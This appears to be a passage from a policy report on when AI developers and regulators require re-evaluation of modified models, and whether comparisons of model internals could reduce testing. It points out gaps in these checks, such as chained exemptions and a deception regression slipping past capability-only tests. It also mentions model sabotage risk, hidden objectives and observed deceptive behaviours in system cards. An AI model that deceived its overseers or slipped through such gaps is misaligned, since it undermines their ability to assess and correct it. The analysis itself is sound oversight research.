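- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
- The signatory knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safety measures. The chapter assumes this for the signatory's own models, and for other models if the signatory has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.
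- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more, separately for each risk:

- After going through the possible risks, the signatory does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant light-weight benchmark of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to that risk. The signatory may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
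- The signatory knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has risen.

Suppose a company fine-tunes an approved model on sales conversations. The new version scores no higher on biology or hacking tests, and nothing in the sales data suggests a new route to a weapon, so it may qualify for less testing on those risks. It would probably not qualify for less testing on harmful manipulation, because training on sales conversations could make it more persuasive.

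The benchmark condition is stricter than it looks, because scores vary by chance. If a new model were exactly as capable as the reference model and each of ten scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 attempts. The permitted margin of error therefore matters, but the chapter does not quantify "negligible". In the regression table at the start of this report, the modified model gained two points on 1,000 items. The 95% margin on that gain is about 2.3 points, so it could be due to chance. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 21,000 items, too many for a light-weight benchmark. These calculations are this report's own. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for measurement error.

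The condition also restricts gains in capability rather than losses, the opposite of an ordinary regression test. A modified model that has become worse at mathematics and programming meets it easily, because the chapter concerns how dangerous a model is, not how well it serves its users. Weaker refusals would count against the model under the last condition, as a change in its safety measures. The provision gives no guidance on checking whether customers' programs will still work, which leaves a company free to decide how to do so.

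### What the EU exemption saves

Signatories can reduce testing most by skipping independent external evaluation. They normally have to get qualified outsiders to evaluate the model as well as evaluating it themselves, but are exempt for any risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer. The European Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and outside evaluators are supposed to get adequate time too, so the exemption could remove a month's work from a release.

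A signatory may also go without external evaluation, regardless of the model, if it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds no qualified evaluator. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Three other duties become lighter for a similarly safe or safer model:

- After release, the signatory need not give independent evaluators free access to the model, or to the version with the fewest safety measures.
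- It need not publish a summary of its report on the model.
- If the model is one of its most capable, it need not send the AI Office an updated report every six months, provided the model qualifies for every risk the signatory has identified.

Only the last of these clearly reduces the developer's own testing, because each updated report must be based on a new full assessment. Before release, the signatory must still run its own evaluations, including the benchmarks it needs to claim the exemption. It must also explain in its report how both models meet their conditions.

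If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The wording does not clearly prevent a signatory from using each exempted model as the reference for the next one. Minor increases could then add up over a series of updates, as small internal changes can.

### Could an internal comparison count in the EU?

An internal comparison could not replace the benchmark scores, because the exemption explicitly requires them. It could support the claim that no known difference raises the risk. A developer might show, for example, that the latents behind refusals were as active as before on the same requests. But the condition covers only known differences and other reasonable grounds for concern, so a developer has little reason to look for unknown differences. The developer could often make the claim without a comparison, and a comparison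 might reveal a difference it would have to explain, such as a stronger latent for deception.

Comparing internals has a better chance of being accepted outside the exemption. When signatories repeat the full assessment, they need not duplicate parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", and the European Commission does not prescribe how to show this. The wording doesn't exclude the argument that a modification left the mechanisms behind some capability unchanged, so the old evaluation of that capability still applies. But a developer would find this argument hard to sustain at present, because no study has measured how often a comparison of internals shows no problem despite an unplanned regression.

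Signatories must also run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, such as after a given amount of training. These need not meet the standards for a full assessment, and signatories use the results to help decide whether to look more closely. An internal comparison would fit well here as a way to decide when to test more.

Elsewhere, the chapter calls for evaluation teams to have access, where appropriate, to activations, gradients and raw output scores. Its non-exhaustive list of evaluation methods includes benchmarks, attempts to provoke harmful behaviour and model organisms, but not comparisons of internals. One of the recitals, the statements of principle at the beginning, favours recognising alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. This recital does not override an explicit benchmark requirement, and a developer would still have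 to demonstrate that its method meets that standard of safety.

This is an interpretation of the wording, and the AI Office could read it differently. The exemption covers loss of control, but the only measurements it specifically requires are of capabilities. Seth and Sankarapu would probably want it to require more, since they argue that behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective.

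### When Anthropic evaluates again

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of one for each model. Each report covers all the models the company has released to the public and some that it uses only internally. It includes evaluations of each model's capabilities and alignment, along with other evidence where appropriate.

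Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, serious misalignment and the automation of AI research. The second is when it determines that a model used inside the company could pose misalignment or automation risks significantly greater than those it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish an analysis.

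The public trigger depends on a gain in capability, so a fine-tuned version that refused fewer dangerous requests but was no more capable would not meet it. Anthropic might not report the change until the next Risk Report. It might still test the version, because it publishes system cards, which describe a model and its evaluations, separately from its Risk Reports.

Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together, if it can justify the grouping. A footnote in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that, across the industry, one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that each release doesn't need its own. Comparing the models' internals could help to justify such a grouping. Version 3.4 allows grouping with "appropriate justification" and specifies no measurements for this, so it leaves more room for internal evidence than the EU's exemption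 does. It also lets Anthropic judge whether a grouping is justified.

Anthropic used to evaluate its models on a fixed timetable. According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), one round of evaluations finished three days after a three-month deadline because its teams were still improving their methods for drawing out what the model could do. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. It justified testing less often by the quality of the tests rather than by evidence that its models had stayed the same.

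In February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. So it did not rely on that judgement alone, and also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

### When OpenAI evaluates again

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets capability thresholds. The company won't deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier model release, so each of these releases calls for evaluation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the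 company was preparing another version of the framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, contains the company's rules for updating an earlier assessment. It explains how OpenAI meets legal requirements in California and the EU, and still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of the company's approach. For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI will update its report after a new risk assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks no longer holds. Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a riskier use of the model, and a serious incident.

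OpenAI also reconsiders the reports on its most capable models every six months. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer under the EU code.

OpenAI's wording differs slightly from the code's. The EU code exempts a model from the six-month update if its capabilities, tendencies and affordances (such as the tools it can use) have not changed. OpenAI mentions only capabilities, and requires that they have not *materially* changed. A model that became more prone to deceive while its capabilities stayed the same would fail the EU's test but could pass OpenAI's. OpenAI's separate rule on reasonable grounds might still require an update, but someone would first have to notice the change. Comparing the model versions' internals might help them do so.

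OpenAI may also run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model, to help decide whether new safeguards or an updated report are needed. Before deployment, it runs a suite of scalable evaluations on a model, and says some of them can help rule out that the model has reached a new threshold. To check the findings, it also considers slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model and third-party evaluations. A comparison of model internals used for screening would therefore have to compete with inexpensive behavioural tests already used for that purpose.

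OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under this approach, a comparison of model internals that found no relevant change would be hard to rely on, because it would have to be sensitive enough to rule out a dangerous gain in capability.

In September 2026 OpenAI also proposed checks at an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. Such a rule would require evidence about checkpoints that may be only days or weeks apart, which would strengthen the case for internal comparison.

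### Approving a change before it happens

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new review of a medical device if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This rule works less well for software that the manufacturer wants to retrain regularly than for a device such as a pacemaker. In 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit authority, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, to approve predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer that follows an approved plan can make the changes described in it without a new submission for each one.

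FDA guidance recommends a three-part plan for modifying devices that use AI. The first part describes the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data, the performance measures and the results a modified version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes affect one another.

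For example, the maker of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans might get approval to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol could require every retrained version to find at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of scans, and to do no worse than its predecessor on images from the older scanners. Only a version that met both requirements could go to hospitals without another review. A version retrained to detect tumours would need another review because the plan doesn't cover that change.

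The manufacturer still has to run the tests, but it avoids a regulatory submission. In effect, the FDA accepts test results it has not yet seen because it has already agreed to the tests and the passing criteria. This is nearly the reverse of measuring an internal change first and then deciding what to test.

The approach could still allow for internal evidence. A manufacturer might propose a protocol that requires a short test after a small internal change and the full suite after a large one. It would have to justify the cut-off in advance, presumably with data from earlier updates, which would require the calibration that is missing today. The plan's narrow scope would help, because a comparison method is easier to calibrate for one kind of retraining on one kind of image than for any update to a general-purpose model.

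### The four regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers renewed evaluation or review | Evidence accepted for doing less | What becomes lighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission: similarly safe or safer model | a new release, or a change that materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | benchmark scores no higher than the reference model's; no materially different harm scenario; no known difference that materially raises the risk | external evaluation, outside access after release, published summaries and six-month updates |
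| Anthropic: Risk Reports | three to six months passing, or a model significantly more capable than those already analysed | the company's judgement that the gain is not significant; a justification for grouping similar models | separate published risk analyses |
| OpenAI: Model Reports under the EU code | reasonable grounds to doubt the earlier assessment, and a check every six months | no material change in capabilities; a more capable model due within a month; the EU exemption | updates to the report |
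| FDA: predetermined change control plan | a significant change outside the approved plan | passing the tests in the approved protocol | new regulatory submissions |

All four regimes mostly reduce outside review and reporting, and developers and manufacturers still run most of their own tests. A company would therefore usually not need permission to shorten its private regression suite by comparing model internals, but it would need permission, or at least a persuasive argument, to use the comparison in place of an outside evaluation.

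### What system cards show

System cards are the most likely place for a company to report that it dropped a test because of a comparison between a model's internals and its predecessor's. In OpenAI's card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a 2026 model, the check for regressions in deception is behavioural. OpenAI gave the model representative prompts and estimated how often it behaved deceptively. The behaviours it measured included two it had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources.

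OpenAI describes these evaluations mainly as a check for worrying regressions. They are an ordinary regression suite applied to deception, and they keep testing for old faults in case they return. OpenAI would have investigated further if results in the most safety-relevant categories had deteriorated more. It took the results as an additional sign that deployment was unlikely to cause a very large increase in misaligned behaviour.

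Anthropic has given internals a larger role, but as an addition to behavioural tests, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic planned alignment assessments that would combine behavioural study, interpretability and deliberate attempts to defeat its own auditing methods.

None of these documents describes a company dropping a behavioural test because a comparison of internals found nothing concerning. The search for such a case covered the policies above and the deception evaluations for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but not the system cards for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. This report therefore leaves open whether either developer compared internals across versions or training stages for those models, and whether it tested less as a result.
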